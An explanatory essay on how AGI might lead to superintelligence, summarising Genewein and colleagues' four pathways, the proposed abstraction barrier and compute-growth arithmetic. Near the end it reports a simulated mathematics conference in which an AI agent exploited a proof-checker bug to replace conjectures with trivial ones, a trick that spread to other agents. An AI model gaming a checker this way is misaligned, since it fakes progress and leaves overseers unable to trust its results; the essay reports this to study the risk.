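A superintelligence may not need any kind of ability that an AGI lacks. With more computing power, software can run faster, keep far more information in working memory, and copy itself along with everything it has learned. A million copies of an AGI, each working a hundred times as fast as a person and sharing what they learn, might meet even Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts.

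A million copies of one model wouldn't necessarily make a good research organization. Large human groups are effective partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies of one model would complement one another in the same way. If the copies all make the same mistake, adding more won't help. The ability to divide up a long project and notice when part of it has gone wrong may therefore matter more for superintelligence than for AGI.

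Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence:

| Pathway | How it would work | What might slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | more computing power, larger models and more data | too little good data; the cost of chips, energy and data centers |
| Paradigm shifts | a fundamentally different design or training method | good ideas get harder to find, and nobody can schedule a breakthrough |
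| Multi-agent collectives | many AGIs cooperate, as people do in companies or markets | copies may be too similar; errors and cheating can spread |
| Recursive improvement | AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI | slow experiments; no reliable way to judge superhuman work |

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow any of the four, though competition between them works against that. Each of the other obstacles has possible remedies too. For example, models can generate some of their own training data, and revenue from AI can pay for more computers. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which obstacles will prove serious.

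Genewein and colleagues describe a possible obstacle they call the *abstraction barrier*. Current models learn mostly from text in which people have already worked out the useful concepts, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained only on writing from before Newton could ever arrive at general relativity. If they are right, superintelligence may require systems that form concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, and the speed of experiments would then limit progress. AI's recent mathematical proofs don't settle whether models can form fundamentally new concepts, since a system could prove a great deal with concepts that people had already invented.

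Nobody has tested this directly, though. Most people would not have discovered relativity with only the knowledge of 1650, so a model's failure to do so would not show that it lacked an ability most people have. Genewein and colleagues think a large collective of models might become superintelligent even if no single model could get past the barrier.

Judging superhuman work could be a more serious problem, because a loop that rewards the wrong thing will get better at it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers but had no power to stop the cheating. In a research loop, a similar bug could make each new model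 look better than the last while real progress stopped.

### Could superintelligence arrive without automated AI research?

If any one of the four pathways could be enough to produce superintelligence, automated AI research would be a precursor but not a necessary condition. People could keep doing the research while models grew larger, or discover a new paradigm themselves.

However, the ability to do AI research is a necessary condition for superintelligence, since AI research is one of the most important cognitive tasks. It isn't necessary for AGI, since most people can't do AI research either. It may still be possible to build a superintelligence without an earlier AI using this ability to help.

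The pathways also overlap. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several at once, with gains on one helping the others. Every pathway needs research, since scaling has depended on finding more efficient algorithms and new paradigms come from research. If people could not do enough of this research, automating it would be necessary in practice.

Spending on computing power can't grow for long at the rate given earlier, 2.5-fold a year, because after ten years it would be more than 9,000 times as high. If it stopped growing while hardware and human research on algorithms continued to improve at the same rates, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 2.2 doublings instead of 3.5. Progress would continue at roughly 60% of its former pace.

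That supports the view that superintelligence could arrive without automated research, but later. The calculation is optimistic, though, because human researchers achieved those gains in algorithms while their numbers and budgets were growing quickly. If AI research became 18 times as hard, as chip research did, a workforce of fixed size might make very little progress. Automation could then be the only practical way to continue, even though it wouldn't be logically or physically necessary.

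Automated research would not be sufficient for superintelligence either. An AI that excels at AI research might still have to wait months for a new chip factory, or run out of improvements that anyone could reliably measure. It also might not be an AGI, because it could design better training methods than any person and still be unable to run a clinic or manage a restaurant. Tests that measure only breadth could therefore miss the system that made much broader ones possible.
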